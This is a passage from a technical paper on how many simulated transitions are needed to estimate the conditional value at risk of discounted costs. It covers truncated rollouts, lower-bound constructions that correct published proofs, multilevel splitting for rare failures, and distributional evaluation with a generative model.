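| 0.999 | 1,000 | 7,598 | 160 trillion | 2,995 | 6.3 billion |

The column to use depends on the purpose of the estimate. Someone setting aside money for repairs needs the error in euros, while a share of B is enough to judge whether the worst rollouts come near the maximum. However, 10% of B is a hundred times as much money at γ = 0.999 as at γ = 0.9.

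The square of the range is a worst case. It is realistic for a process that either turns faulty at the first step and costs K at every step, or never turns faulty and costs nothing, so that D is either B or 0. In most processes, good and bad stretches partly cancel within a rollout. Fox and Glynn (1989), in *Simulating Discounted Costs*, prove that for processes that keep returning to a state from which they start afresh, the mean and variance of D both grow in proportion to the effective horizon as the discount rate falls towards zero. The standard deviation therefore grows only as the square root of the horizon. Once D is roughly normal, the number of rollouts for a fixed ε should grow like 1/(1−γ) and the number of transitions like 1/(1−γ)².

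Processes that incur a cost only once require even less sampling. Their range is the single cost C for any discount factor, so γ affects the guarantee only through T. Lower bounds are needed to determine whether a better estimator could improve on these rates for the hardest processes.

### A budget for costs between 0 and 1

Take the middle row of the table with ε = 10. Costs lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, and the range is 100. Truncation may use up 5 of the 10, so γ^T must be at most 0.05, which first happens at T = 299. The sampling error must also stay below 5:

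m = 11 × log(120) × 100²/(0.01 × 5²) ≈ 2.1 million

The total is about 630 million transitions. A simulator that takes a thousand steps per second would need just over a week.

Splitting ε equally between truncation and sampling error is convenient but uses more transitions than necessary. Truncation error shrinks exponentially with rollout length, while sampling error shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of rollouts. With T = 449, the truncation error is at most 1.1, and the bound requires about 650,000 rollouts, or 292 million transitions, less than half as many as the equal split requires. With T below 230, the truncation term alone exceeds 10, so the bound can't guarantee the target accuracy with any number of rollouts.

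A rough calculation for one particular system gives a far smaller number. Take the earlier example in which one rollout in 200 costs 100 and the true CVaR is 50, and suppose that the costly rollouts are faulty from the first step and cost 1 at every step. The standard error of the estimate, from the formula for two-valued costs, is

(100/0.01) × √(0.005 × 0.995/n) ≈ 705/√n

If the estimate is approximately normal, it lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true value 95% of the time. For this margin to be 10, n must be about 19,000, whereas the guarantee requires 110 times as many rollouts.

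The gap has several causes:

- Reserving half of ε for truncation multiplies the number of rollouts by 4. The normal calculation ignores truncation.
- A failure probability of τ/2 gives only about half the largest possible variance, and the guarantee has to allow for the largest. This accounts for a factor of 2. The bound in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, which uses the CVaR in place of part of the range, would recover it.
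- The remaining factor of about 14 comes from loose constants and from covering every distribution at every sample size. The constant of Kagrecha and colleagues removes more than 4 of it and leaves about 3.

The smaller number is the better prediction of what the simulation will need if the system behaves as described. It assumes that the failure probability and the size of the failure are known, so it is not a guarantee. An engineer could estimate both from a pilot run, but Fox and Glynn warn that confidence intervals based on estimated variances may need many rollouts to reach their stated coverage. With a failure probability of 0.005, a pilot of 200 rollouts contains no failures more than a third of the time.

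### The breaking machine

The general bound can also be far from the truth in the other direction, when the actual range is much smaller than K/(1−γ). An example is the machine that breaks with probability 0.00001 per step, at a one-time cost of C. With γ = 0.99, its CVaR at τ = 0.01 is about 0.1C.

Suppose that rollouts stop after 500 steps. Only 0.5% of them contain a break, which is less than the tail fraction, so the truncated CVaR is simply the truncated mean divided by τ. The geometric series for the mean now stops at step 500:

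E[D_T] = E[D] × (1 − (0.99 × 0.99999)^500) ≈ 0.9935 × E[D]

Truncation therefore lowers the answer by 0.65%. The general bound, with K = C, allows for a loss of

0.99^500 × C/0.01 ≈ 0.66C

which is more than six times the CVaR itself. The bound assumes that the machine could incur the full cost C at every step after the cut. Someone who knows that the break happens only once can use 0.99^500 × C, or 0.0066C, which is still ten times the real loss but already small enough to be useful.

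Not knowing this fact does not matter much for truncation alone, where getting the general bound down to 1% of the answer takes 1,146 steps instead of 500. It matters far more for the number of rollouts, which scales with the square of the range.

Suppose that the estimate should lie within 20% of the truth, or 0.02C, with 95% probability. The standard deviation of D is 22.4 times its mean, so the normal approximation gives

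n = (1.96 × 22.4/0.2)² ≈ 48,000

rollouts, or 24 million transitions at 500 steps each. A batch of that size contains about 240 breaks. That is well below the 480 places in its worst 1%, so the estimate is exactly the sample mean divided by τ.

Even with no allowance for truncation error, the high-probability bound requires 13 million rollouts if the engineer knows that the range is C. If the engineer uses K/(1−γ) = 100C as the range instead, it requires 130 billion.

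A bound that uses the variance as well as the range removes most of the difference between 48,000 and 13 million. Wang and colleagues rely on such a bound, Bernstein's inequality, which gives about 150,000 rollouts for the mean of the machine's discounted cost. They also describe a version that replaces the true variance with the sample variance. Its error terms are slightly larger, but an engineer can apply it without knowing how often the machine breaks.

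### Late failures under discounting

The short rollouts are enough for the breaking machine only because discounting gives late breaks almost no weight. At γ = 0.99, a break at step 500 counts for only 0.7% of its cost. At that step 99.5% of these machines are still running, and all of them will eventually break. The estimate can therefore be accurate to within a few per cent even though the rollouts miss almost all of the failures.

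This can reverse the ranking of two systems. For example, a machine that always runs for 500 steps and then breaks has a discounted cost of 0.0066C in every rollout, so its CVaR is also 0.0066C. By this measure it is 15 times safer than the machine that breaks once in 100,000 steps on average, even though, if a step is one second, it breaks within nine minutes of every start.

More rollouts can't correct this, because 0.0066C is the true CVaR for that γ. The discount factor has to reflect how much a later failure matters. If the engineer cares about roughly the first 10,000 steps, γ = 0.9999 is more suitable, because a break at step 500 then keeps 95% of its cost.

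For the randomly breaking machine, such a change reduces the computation needed for the estimate, although the general bound suggests a large increase because the horizon becomes a hundred times longer. The worst 1% of rollouts are still those that break within the first 1,005 steps, but their discounted costs now all lie between 0.90C and C. The CVaR rises from 0.1C to 0.95C, and the estimate hardly varies because it no longer depends on a few very early breaks. A thousand rollouts of 2,000 steps, 2 million transitions in all, give a standard error of about 2% of the true value.

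Rollouts of 2,000 steps are enough even though the effective horizon is 10,000. In a batch of 1,000 rollouts, at least ten almost always break by step 2,000, and the ten earliest breaks make up the worst 1%. Later breaks cost less, so they would not displace any of these ten. Truncating at 2,000 steps fails when costs recur, because a rollout with a low cost at that point can still accumulate a large total.

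The engineer also learns less from the easier estimate about how often the machine breaks. If it broke three times as often, the CVaR at γ = 0.9999 would rise only from 0.95C to 0.98C. The mean cost, or a count of breaks over a stated number of steps, is much more sensitive to this frequency.

### Other ways to end a rollout

Work on truncation began with the mean. Fox and Glynn asked how the length of rollouts should change as the budget of computing time grows. With a constant discount rate, the truncation error shrinks like γ^T and the sampling error like √(T/N). Balancing them gives a length of about

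T ≈ log(N)/(2 log(1/γ))

which is 687 steps for a million transitions at γ = 0.99. The formula leaves out a constant that depends on the process. CVaR has the same two rates, so the length should grow with the budget in the same way.

It is also provably better to make rollouts too long than too short. Rollouts that are too long by a constant factor multiply the error by only the square root of that factor. If they are too short by a constant factor, the truncation error eventually dominates and the estimate converges more slowly. Even with the best length, the error falls as √(log N/N), slightly more slowly than the usual 1/√N, because the rollouts must get longer as N grows.

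Fox and Glynn offer two ways to remove the logarithm. One is random stopping, which preserves the mean but generally not the CVaR. The other cuts a long run into cycles at each return to a fixed state and computes the expected discounted cost from averages over the cycles. This works because the expected cost of a run equals the expected cost of its first cycle plus the discounted expectation of the rest, but CVaR doesn't split up in this way.

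Their example is a queue with unlimited servers, where the cost is the number of customers present. They calculated the mean squared errors exactly, which correspond to these typical errors:

| Queue | True mean cost | Fixed truncation | Random stopping | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short service, low discount rate, budget of 100,000 time units | 67 | 0.41 | 3.2 | 0.21 |
| Long service, higher discount rate, budget of 100 million time units | 501 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 135 |

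With long service times the queue almost never empties, so there are hardly any complete cycles to average. Fixed truncation always performs nearly as well as the best method in the comparison, although in theory it does worse once the budget is large enough. This is reassuring for CVaR, because fixed truncation is the only one of the three methods that applies to it directly.

Newer work allows rollouts of different lengths within one budget. *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Policy Evaluation* (2024) builds on a fixed schedule by Poiani and colleagues that mixes short and long rollouts. This schedule minimises a general confidence interval for the mean, but it can be a poor choice for a particular process. For example, if all the cost falls at the last step, every shortened rollout misses it. The paper therefore develops methods that choose the lengths as data come in, to reduce the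 error of the final estimate directly.

Mixing rollout lengths works for the mean because the mean of D is the sum of the mean discounted costs of each step. An estimator can take the early steps from many short rollouts and the late steps from a few long ones. The CVaR also depends on which early and late costs occur together in the same rollout, and a rollout that stops at step 50 does not show the costs that would have followed. In general, the missing part can only be bounded as before, by γ^50 K/(1−γ), which is 61% of the range at γ = 0.99.

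## Proofs that no estimator can do with fewer samples

When single-step costs lie between 0 and K, the truncated estimator needs on the order of K²/((1−γ)³τε²) transitions, up to logarithmic factors. Another estimator might need far fewer, and ruling that out requires a lower bound for all estimators.

### Restarts and worst cases

As before, after each step the observer can let the unknown process continue or restart it from its starting distribution, but can't choose the state it restarts in. Metelli, Mutti and Restelli (2023), in *A Tale of Sampling and Estimation in Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, call the rule for this choice a reset policy, which can depend on everything observed so far. The truncated estimator uses the simplest one, restarting every T steps, but a lower bound must also cover rules that abandon an uneventful rollout early or extend an interesting one.

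Some quantities can't be estimated accurately without restarts. Metelli and colleagues show this with a process that starts in state A or state B with equal probability and, in the extreme case, stays there forever. The cost per step is zero in B, and in A it is either always 1 or always −1. Half of all runs start in B and provide no information about the cost of A, however long they last. An estimator that can't restart therefore has at least a 25% chance of a large error for one of the two possible costs.

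A lower bound is a worst-case claim that, for every estimator with n samples, some process in a stated class makes the error at least ε with probability at least δ. Other processes in the class may be easy, and the hard one may change with n and ε. The class matters as much as the rate, because a larger class contains more processes on which an estimator can fail. To show that the truncated estimator is nearly optimal, we need a lower bound for the class its guarantee covers, processes with bounded single-step costs.

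### The dispute over the mean

Metelli and colleagues proved a lower bound for the mean, the simplest case. They multiply the mean discounted cost by 1−γ, which makes it a weighted average of the single-step costs. Their hard case again has two states, B, which costs nothing, and A, which costs 1 in one version and −1 in the other. The transition probabilities are the same in both versions, so an estimator can distinguish them only from samples that include A. If the scaled means are ε and −ε and the samples never include A, the estimator gives the same answer for both versions, which is off by at least ε in one of them.

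A number β between 0 and 1 describes how long the process tends to stay in a state. At β = 0, each state is independent of the previous one. The scaled mean equals ε if the process starts in A with probability ε(1−βγ) and moves from B to A with the same probability. Restarting is then no better than continuing as a way to find A. The chance of missing A throughout n samples is (1 − ε(1−βγ))ⁿ, and the error probability is at least half of that. To bring it down to δ, an estimator needs about

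n ≈ log(1/(2δ)) / (ε(1−βγ))

samples. The published theorem expresses the result through the variance σ² of the single-step cost:

error ≥ √(σ² log(1/(2δ)) / (n(1−βγ)))

Metelli and colleagues summarise this as an error of order 1/√(n(1−βγ)), which would mean that on the order of 1/ε² samples are needed. Thoppe and colleagues object that σ² isn't a constant in this proof. Because A is so rare, σ² = ε(1−ε), and substituting this leaves an error of order 1/n, or only about 1/ε samples. For β = 0, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the proof shows that at least about 230 samples are needed. Treating σ² as a constant, say 1/4, would give a minimum of about 5,800.

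Both papers are partly right. The theorem is correct with σ² left in the formula, and Metelli and colleagues do call their rate instance-dependent. In that form, the theorem reflects the ordinary fact that a quantity with a small variance takes fewer samples to estimate. But the proof doesn't establish a rate of 1/ε² for the worst case over all costs between −1 and 1.

A different pair of processes shows that the rate is nevertheless correct. Let A cost 1 and B cost 0, and let each state be A with probability ½+ε in one version and ½−ε in the other, independently of the past. A now appears about half the time, and the estimator has to measure its frequency accurately. The variance of each cost stays close to 1/4, and a standard testing argument shows that at least about 2,000 samples are needed for the same ε and δ.

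The original proof also needs a stricter definition of an estimator. Metelli and colleagues give the estimator the whole cost function, so it could look up the cost of A without visiting A. In the conference version of their paper, Thoppe and colleagues specify that the estimator uses only the costs it observes.

The dispute also affects how the bound depends on the discount factor. An error of ε in the unscaled mean is an error of (1−γ)ε on the scale Metelli and colleagues use. If β = γ, the process stays in each state for a time comparable to the effective horizon, and 1−βγ is about 2(1−γ). With a constant σ², the theorem would then give a lower bound on the order of 1/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, the same cubic growth as in the upper bound for CVaR. With the actual σ², the lower bound is only on the order of 1/((1−γ)²ε).

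### A rarely visited state with an enormous cost

Thoppe and colleagues' first theorem applies the idea of the unseen state to VaR and CVaR. At every step, including the first, the process is in state A with probability p and in B otherwise. B costs nothing. A also costs nothing in one version, but in the other it costs

2ε × exp(1/ε²)

The first version has a VaR and a CVaR of 0. For the second, we consider a window of i steps, where i is about 1/(ε² log(1/γ)). Discounting over the whole window multiplies a cost by γ^i, or about exp(−1/ε²), which exactly offsets the exponential in the cost of A. A single visit to A anywhere in the window therefore makes the discounted cost at least 2ε. We choose p so that (1−p)^i = α, where (1−p)^i is the fraction of rollouts that pass through the window without visiting A. The remaining fraction τ of rollouts all cost at least 2ε, so both the VaR and the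 CVaR are at least 2ε.

An observer who has not seen A after n transitions cannot tell the versions apart. The probability of this is

(1−p)ⁿ = α^(n/i) ≈ exp(−nε² log(1/α) log(1/γ))

Thoppe and colleagues give the last expression as their lower bound on the error probability. Two small slips affect the constants. The argument gives only half this probability, because the estimator may be right for one of the two versions, and the final step drops the half. The paper also rounds i down, which turns the last inequality the wrong way. Rounding i up repairs that step. With the half restored, an error probability of δ requires

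n ≥ log(1/(2δ)) / (ε² log(1/α) log(1/γ)) ≈ log(1/(2δ)) / (τ(1−γ)ε²)

since log(1/α) is close to τ and log(1/γ) is close to 1−γ when both are small. The bound therefore contains the tail fraction and one factor of the horizon, although the paper's summary tables list only 1/ε². At α = γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it requires 2.3 million transitions.

The paper's bound on the average error loses both factors. To derive it, Thoppe and colleagues multiply ε by the probability of an error that large and then set ε = 1/√n. The exponent shrinks to −log(1/α) log(1/γ), which is −0.0001 in the example, so the bound is practically 1/√n. A larger ε gives a better result. With ε = 1/√(2n log(1/α) log(1/γ)), the average error is at least

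0.21/√(n log(1/α) log(1/γ)) ≈ 0.21/√(nτ(1−γ))

even with the missing half included. In the example this is 21/√n, and bringing the average error below a given level takes more than 400 times as many transitions as the published bound suggests.

The theorem's weakness is the size of A's cost, which at ε = 0.1 is 0.2 × exp(100), or about 5 × 10⁴², for a state that appears about once in a million steps. The CVaR of the second version is then more than 10⁴⁰ rather than 0.2. An estimator that misses A is wrong by that amount, although the error stated in the theorem is 0.1.

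Because ε appears inside an exponential, the hidden cost also depends on the unit of money. An accuracy of 0.1 euros is the same as 10 cents, but working in euros gives a bound of 2.3 million transitions and a hidden cost with 43 digits, while working in cents gives a bound of 228 transitions and a hidden cost of about 20 cents. Both bounds are valid, but they describe different hard cases.

Thoppe and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that the 1/ε² rate follows from the cost they chose. A suitable larger cost would give 1/ε³ or any higher power, because the bound would then cover a larger class of cost functions. Their class has no limit on costs, so no finite number of samples is enough. For any n, we can make A so rare that n transitions almost certainly miss it and so expensive that it still raises the CVaR by 2ε. Every estimator then has an error probability of nearly one half for one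 of the two versions.

With costs of at most K, the unseen state gives a much smaller bound. CVaR can't exceed the mean divided by τ, and the mean in this process is at most pK/(1−γ). A CVaR of 2ε therefore requires p to be at least 2ετ(1−γ)/K, and a state this common usually appears within about

K/(2τ(1−γ)ε)

transitions. For K = 1 and the numbers above, the lower bound falls from 2.3 million to about 115,000 transitions, and halving ε only doubles it. The mean in the proof of Metelli and colleagues has the same limitation. When costs are bounded, a state that matters little enough to change the answer by only ε can be rare, but its probability must be at least proportional to ε. A rate of 1/ε² has to come from two processes that both show the costly state often enough to count.

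### Normally distributed costs

The second theorem of Thoppe and colleagues (3.5 in the conference version, 3.4 in the preprint) uses a process with only one state, so it doesn't rely on a rare state. Each step's cost is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean (1−γ)μ and variance 1−γ². The discounted sum of these costs, D, is normal with mean μ and variance 1, so its CVaR is μ plus a constant that depends only on α. The CVaRs for μ = ε and μ = −ε therefore differ by 2ε.

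Comparing the versions requires a measure of how much evidence n observed costs provide. Thoppe and colleagues write each single-step cost as a weighted sum of two independent draws from the distribution of D. An observer with 2n complete draws of D could reproduce the n single-step costs, so a limit for the complete draws also applies to the single-step costs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two versions is 2ε² per draw of D, or 4nε² for 2n draws. Pinsker's inequality, which limits how reliably any test can separate two distributions with a given divergence, then gives

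error probability ≥ ½(1 − ε√(2n))

This proves a rate of 1/ε² without any exponentially large cost, but the bound does not depend on γ because the argument replaces single-step costs with draws of D. One draw of D contains the outcome of a whole rollout, while the observer gets one noisy step at a time.

Comparing the single-step costs directly is both simpler and stronger. Their means differ by 2(1−γ)ε and their variance is 1−γ², so the divergence per step is

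(2(1−γ)ε)² / (2(1−γ²)) = 2ε²(1−γ)/(1+γ)

The published proof allows 4ε² per step, which is 2(1+γ)/(1−γ) times the value from the direct comparison. Using the direct comparison raises the required number of transitions by the same factor, which is close to 4/(1−γ) for a long horizon and equals 398 at γ = 0.99. With ε = 0.1, each step then has a mean of plus or minus 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so a single step is almost pure noise. At this accuracy, the published theorem rules out at most about 12 transitions, while the same proof with the direct comparison rules out about 5,000.

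For this pair, the improved bound can't be raised by more than a constant factor. An observer who knows the variance can estimate μ by averaging the n costs and dividing by 1−γ, with a standard error of √((1+γ)/((1−γ)n)), which is about 0.1 after 20,000 steps. The tail fraction doesn't appear because the two distributions differ only by a shift, which is as easy to detect in the middle as in the tail.

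### The dependence on the error probability

Thoppe and colleagues rewrite their second bound to say that, with probability at least δ, the error is at least

log(1/(2δ)) / √(8n)

Their upper bound contains √log(6/δ) rather than a full logarithm, and they say a better lower bound should close this gap. But the lower-bound theorem applies only when ε is at most 1/√(8n). The expression above meets this condition only if log(1/(2δ)) is at most 1, so δ must be at least 1/(2e), or about 0.18. The formula is therefore not proved for smaller error probabilities such as 5%, and the reported gap does not exist in the proven results.

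A lower bound can't grow faster than an upper bound for the same processes, because it would eventually exceed the upper bound. For the normal costs above, the error of the sample average grows only as √log(1/δ).

A remark on the first theorem contains a similar error, because it uses a substitution that is valid only when δ is at least 1/e. Solving the theorem correctly for ε shows that ε grows as √log(1/δ), as in the upper bound.

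Small values of δ need a different inequality from Pinsker's, which gives no information once the total divergence reaches 2. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality states that the two error probabilities of any test add up to at least half of exp(−divergence). *Chernoff Sampling for Active Testing and Extension to Active Regression* (2020) restates it in this form, and *On f-Divergences* (2018) calculates that, in its version for the distance between two distributions, it becomes the sharper of the two once the divergence exceeds 1.594. Combined with the divergence per step, it gives

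n ≥ (1+γ) log(1/(4δ)) / (2(1−γ)ε²)

for every δ below 1/4. At γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 16,000 transitions. The number of samples now grows with log(1/δ), as it does in the upper bound.

### A corridor before the risk

Thoppe and colleagues conclude that their upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors, but the bounds cover different processes. The upper bound assumes single-step costs of at most K. The first lower bound needs a cost of order exp(1/ε²), and the second uses normally distributed costs, which have no maximum. Neither lower bound rules out a much better estimator for bounded costs.

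The second hard case becomes bounded if each step costs K or 0, with the probability of K equal to ½ plus or minus ε(1−γ)/K. For a long horizon, D is nearly normal, and the two CVaRs differ by about 2ε. Distinguishing the two probabilities takes on the order of K²/((1−γ)²ε²) transitions, which is still below the upper bound by a factor of 1/τ and one factor of the horizon.

The following calculation gives both factors. It is not a published theorem, but it uses only standard tools. Suppose every rollout starts at the entrance of a corridor of L = 1/(1−γ) states and crosses it one state per step, at zero cost. From the last state, the process moves with probability p to a faulty state, where it stays forever and incurs cost K at every step. Otherwise it moves to a safe state, where it stays forever at zero cost.

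A faulty rollout starts paying at step L, so its discounted cost is

R = γ^L × K/(1−γ) ≈ 0.37 × K/(1−γ)

The corridor delays the cost by one effective horizon. This reduces the maximum discounted cost by a constant factor, but the maximum still grows at the same rate with the horizon. D is R with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the Bernoulli pair used for independent rollouts also works here, with R in place of B. For ε up to R/4, p is τ/2 in one version and τ/2 + 2ετ/R in the other, and the CVaRs differ by 2ε.

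Suppose the observer knows everything about the process except which of the two values p has. Only the move out of the corridor gives information about p. Waiting in the safe or faulty state adds nothing, and restarting halfway along the corridor wastes the steps already taken. Each such move requires a full walk of L steps, so n transitions contain at most n/L of them, whatever reset policy the observer uses.

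A draw provides the same evidence as an independent rollout from this pair, so the divergence is at most

8τε² / (R²(1−τ/2))

per draw. The observer may decide when to restart on the basis of earlier draws, so the draws don't come on a fixed schedule. The chain rule for divergence covers this case: the total is the expected number of draws times the divergence per draw. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) uses the same rule in a lower bound for a related problem. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, an error probability of at most δ then requires

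n ≥ L × R²(1−τ/2) log(1/(4δ)) / (8τε²)

Substituting L and R, for small τ and γ near 1, gives

n ≥ 0.017 × K² log(1/(4δ)) / ((1−γ)³τε²)

The lower bound has the same powers of K, 1−γ, τ and ε as the guarantee for the truncated estimator, with the length of the walk in place of the rollout length. The main remaining difference is that the rollout length, T ≈ log(2B/ε)/(1−γ), includes a logarithm, while the corridor has only 1/(1−γ). A better estimator might remove that logarithm, but under these restart rules, no estimator can reduce the powers for all processes with bounded costs.

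Wang and colleagues use a related construction for learning to choose actions. They place all the rewards in the last layer of a branching process, so each path becomes one option in a simpler choice problem. Their bound on the learner's total loss includes the factor 1/√τ but doesn't depend on the length of the process, because they count whole rollouts and scale each rollout's total reward to lie between 0 and 1. The corridor calculation keeps costs in their original units and counts transitions, so its result includes all three factors of the horizon.

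Results for the mean support the cubic growth. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, cite a lower bound by Azar and colleagues of order SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples for learning the values of the best policy, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) proves that finding a near-optimal policy takes this many samples times log(SA/δ), with upper and lower bounds that agree up to constants. These results assume a simulator that can start in any state, which would let an observer skip the corridor, so the third factor of 1/(1−γ) has to arise differently. It can come from a costly state that the process leaves only about once per effective horizon. The mean then depends on the exit probability, and few of the transitions sampled from that state are exits.

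Published lower bounds for recursive CVaR are higher, but they don't apply to the static CVaR of D. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) proves a lower bound of order (1−γτ)SA/(τ(1−γ)⁴ε²) for finding a near-optimal policy. One of the four factors of 1/(1−γ) cancels when τ is at least γ, where the measure is close to the ordinary mean. Mortensen and Talebi find that the recursive problem scales with the tail fraction as 1/τ², compared with 1/τ for static CVaR. Using these recursive rates for the worst 1% of totals would overestimate the number of samples needed.

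The corridor bound has the right powers of the parameters, but its constant is small. With K = 1, γ = 0.99, τ = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the corridor has 100 states and a faulty rollout has a discounted cost of 36.6. The two failure probabilities are 0.0050 and 0.0055, and the lower bound is 2.7 million transitions. The guarantee for the truncated estimator requires 111 billion transitions, about 40,000 times as many.

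A normal approximation estimates how many samples are actually needed. At p = 0.005, the standard error of the CVaR estimate is about 258/√m for m rollouts, so an error margin of 1 at 95% confidence takes about 256,000 rollouts. If the layout is known, each rollout can stop at the end of the corridor, and the total is 26 million transitions. If it isn't known and each rollout runs for the 528 steps that the guarantee prescribes, the total is about 135 million. The larger total is still less than 1/800 of the guarantee's upper bound, and the smaller is about ten times the lower bound. For this process, most of the gap between the two bounds comes from loose constants in the upper bound.

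## Theory of estimators that use parts of rollouts

The truncated estimator starts every rollout at the beginning and uses only its total cost. A simulator often lets an engineer do more, such as saving a state partway through a rollout and restarting from it, or estimating the transition probabilities and calculating the CVaR from them. These methods greatly reduce the number of samples needed for some failures but hardly help with others.

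### Estimating a failure in stages

Suppose a plant's main cooling pump stops in one rollout in 100, and the backup pump then fails to start one time in 100. A rollout has cost B if both pumps fail and 0 otherwise, so the failure probability p is 1 in 10,000. At τ = 0.01 the CVaR is pB/τ = 0.01B, so any relative error in p produces the same relative error in the CVaR.

With whole rollouts, the relative standard error is √((1−p)/(np)). For an accuracy of 20% at 95% confidence, 1.96 standard errors must equal 0.2, so

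n = (1.96/0.2)² × (1−p)/p ≈ 960,000

Only about 9,600 of these rollouts test the backup pump at all, because in the others the main pump keeps working. The engineer can instead save the state in which the main pump has just stopped and estimate the two probabilities separately, with m runs from the start and m runs from the saved state. The product of the two observed frequencies estimates p. Its relative variance is very nearly the sum of the two separate ones, each 99/m, so

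m = (1.96/0.2)² × 198 ≈ 19,000

That makes about 38,000 runs in total, 25 times fewer than before. The runs in the second batch are shorter because they begin partway through.

The general method is multilevel splitting, which *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) traces back to Kahn and Harris in 1951. As *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) defines it, the engineer gives each outcome a score and fixes a series of rising levels. The probability of passing the last level is the product of the probabilities of passing each level given the one before, and each factor gets its own estimate. With k stages of probability q each, the calculation above becomes

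n = (1.96/0.2)² × k²(1−q)/q

Estimating the same p of 1 in 10,000 takes about 14,000 runs with four stages, each passed with probability 1 in 10. For a failure probability of one in a million, six such stages take about 31,000 runs, while whole rollouts take 96 million. Under this formula, the total is smallest when the probability per stage is about one in five, and it then grows with the square of log(1/p) rather than with 1/p.

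In practice the saved states differ. The 19,000 first-stage runs produce about 190 of them, and the engineer starts 100 copies from each. If the backup pump fails with probability 0.019 from half of these states and 0.001 from the other half, 190 states are a rather small sample of the mixture, and the margin of error grows from 20% to about 24%. In 1999 Glasserman and colleagues studied how many copies to use, and according to *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026), their analysis supports keeping the expected number of runs stable from level to level. If there are fewer copies, the runs die out before they reach the failure, while more copies multiply the computation at each level.

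The classical work mostly estimates a single probability, but *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* extends splitting to the whole distribution of a process's final value. Estimating CVaR requires a similar extension when costs vary. Each copy keeps the discounted cost and elapsed time of the run it came from, and receives a hundredth of that run's weight. The CVaR estimate is then the weighted average cost of the costliest runs that together make up a share τ of the total weight.

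### What splitting requires

Splitting works only if the failure has a recognisable precursor and the simulator can save and reload the state in which the precursor occurs. Splitting also needs some randomness after that point, or all the copies will end the same way.

Someone also has to define the score. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) describes it as a function that assigns every state an importance, and notes that efficiency depends strongly on the levels at which runs split. Adaptive versions still need a score, but they choose the levels from the runs, for instance by taking the score that the best fifth of runs have reached.

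Precursors can be hard to see, since a component with a timer may be about to fail although nothing visible has changed. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) handles such cases by searching backwards from the failure states and using the upper and lower limits of the running timers to judge how close a state is to failure. The paper presents a prototype and preliminary results on one example from reliability engineering.

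A score that misses a route to failure can make the estimate wrong by more than its stated margin. Suppose that a pipe in the cooling plant also bursts without warning in one rollout in 20,000, at the same cost. The true p is then 1.5 in 10,000. There is a 39% chance that none of the 19,000 first-stage runs contains a burst. In that case the estimate will be around 1 in 10,000, which is a third too low, with a stated margin of 20%. By contrast, the 960,000 whole rollouts would contain about 48 bursts.

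The machine that breaks with probability 0.00001 per step has no precursor. Every working state is the same, so restarting from one of them brings the engineer no closer to a break. The engineer can instead count breaks per transition, because the CVaR at γ = 0.99 is almost exactly proportional to the probability of a break per step. A relative accuracy of 20% takes about 96 breaks, or 9.6 million transitions, compared with 24 million for the truncated rollouts. Counting needs fewer transitions because it gives every break the same weight, whereas discounted totals give late breaks almost no weight. The saving also depends on knowing that the machine doesn't age. If it did age and the wear were visible, the wear would be a precursor and splitting would help.

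The corridor process in the previous section lies between these cases because restarting at the corridor's exit skips the walk but the failure is still a single improbable move.

### Learning the distribution of discounted cost

The two-stage calculation estimates two transition probabilities and combines them. Distributional policy evaluation does the same with the transition probabilities from every state. It needs a generative model, a simulator that can start in any state. The engineer draws N transitions from each state, treats the observed frequencies as the true transition probabilities, and calculates the whole distribution of D from them. The calculation is recursive because the discounted cost from a state is the cost of the present step plus γ times the discounted cost from the next state.

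A computer can't store an arbitrary distribution, so *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Rowland, Wenliang and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid of m equally spaced costs. If a cost falls between two grid points, the method splits its probability between them in proportion to how close each one is. On a grid of 0, 10, 20 and so on, 99% of the probability of a cost of 9.9 goes to 10 and 1% goes to 0. This keeps the mean but widens the distribution, so with exact transition probabilities, the method can overestimate the CVaR but never underestimate it. The grid probabilities satisfy a system of linear equations, which the method solves directly instead of by repeated updates.

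They measure the error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the two distribution functions, or equivalently the average gap between corresponding quantiles. For single-step costs between 0 and 1, the distance is at most ε from every starting state, with high probability, when N is of order

1/((1−γ)³ε²)

up to logarithms. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, had needed one more factor of the horizon. The lower bound for the mean has the same three factors as the new result, so Rowland and colleagues conclude that learning the whole distribution is essentially no harder than learning the mean.

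A finer grid requires more computation but no extra samples. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the theorem requires 40,001 grid points. For a process with five states, the full matrix of the linear system would have 40 billion entries, although most are usually zero. In experiments that included a random five-state process, the method generally beat an alternative based on quantiles when γ was large or the grid was fine. The alternative did better with small γ and few points, because it can move its points to where the costs are. The reported errors are Wasserstein distances, so they don't directly measure accuracy in the tail.

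### From Wasserstein distance to CVaR

Rowland and colleagues note that the Wasserstein distance also bounds the error in CVaR, but the bound is loose when τ is small. CVaR averages the quantiles over only the worst fraction τ of rollouts, so if the distributions differ only there, the CVaR error can be as large as the distance divided by τ. For example, if one system never incurs a cost and another incurs a cost of 1 in a fraction τ of rollouts, the distance between their cost distributions is τ, but their CVaRs differ by 1.

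To keep the CVaR error within ε, the distance must therefore be at most τε, which raises N to order 1/((1−γ)³τ²ε²) per state. For the truncated estimator, the factor of 1/τ² is only 1/τ, and the total doesn't grow with the number of states. At γ = 0.99, τ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the grid would also need 400 million points.

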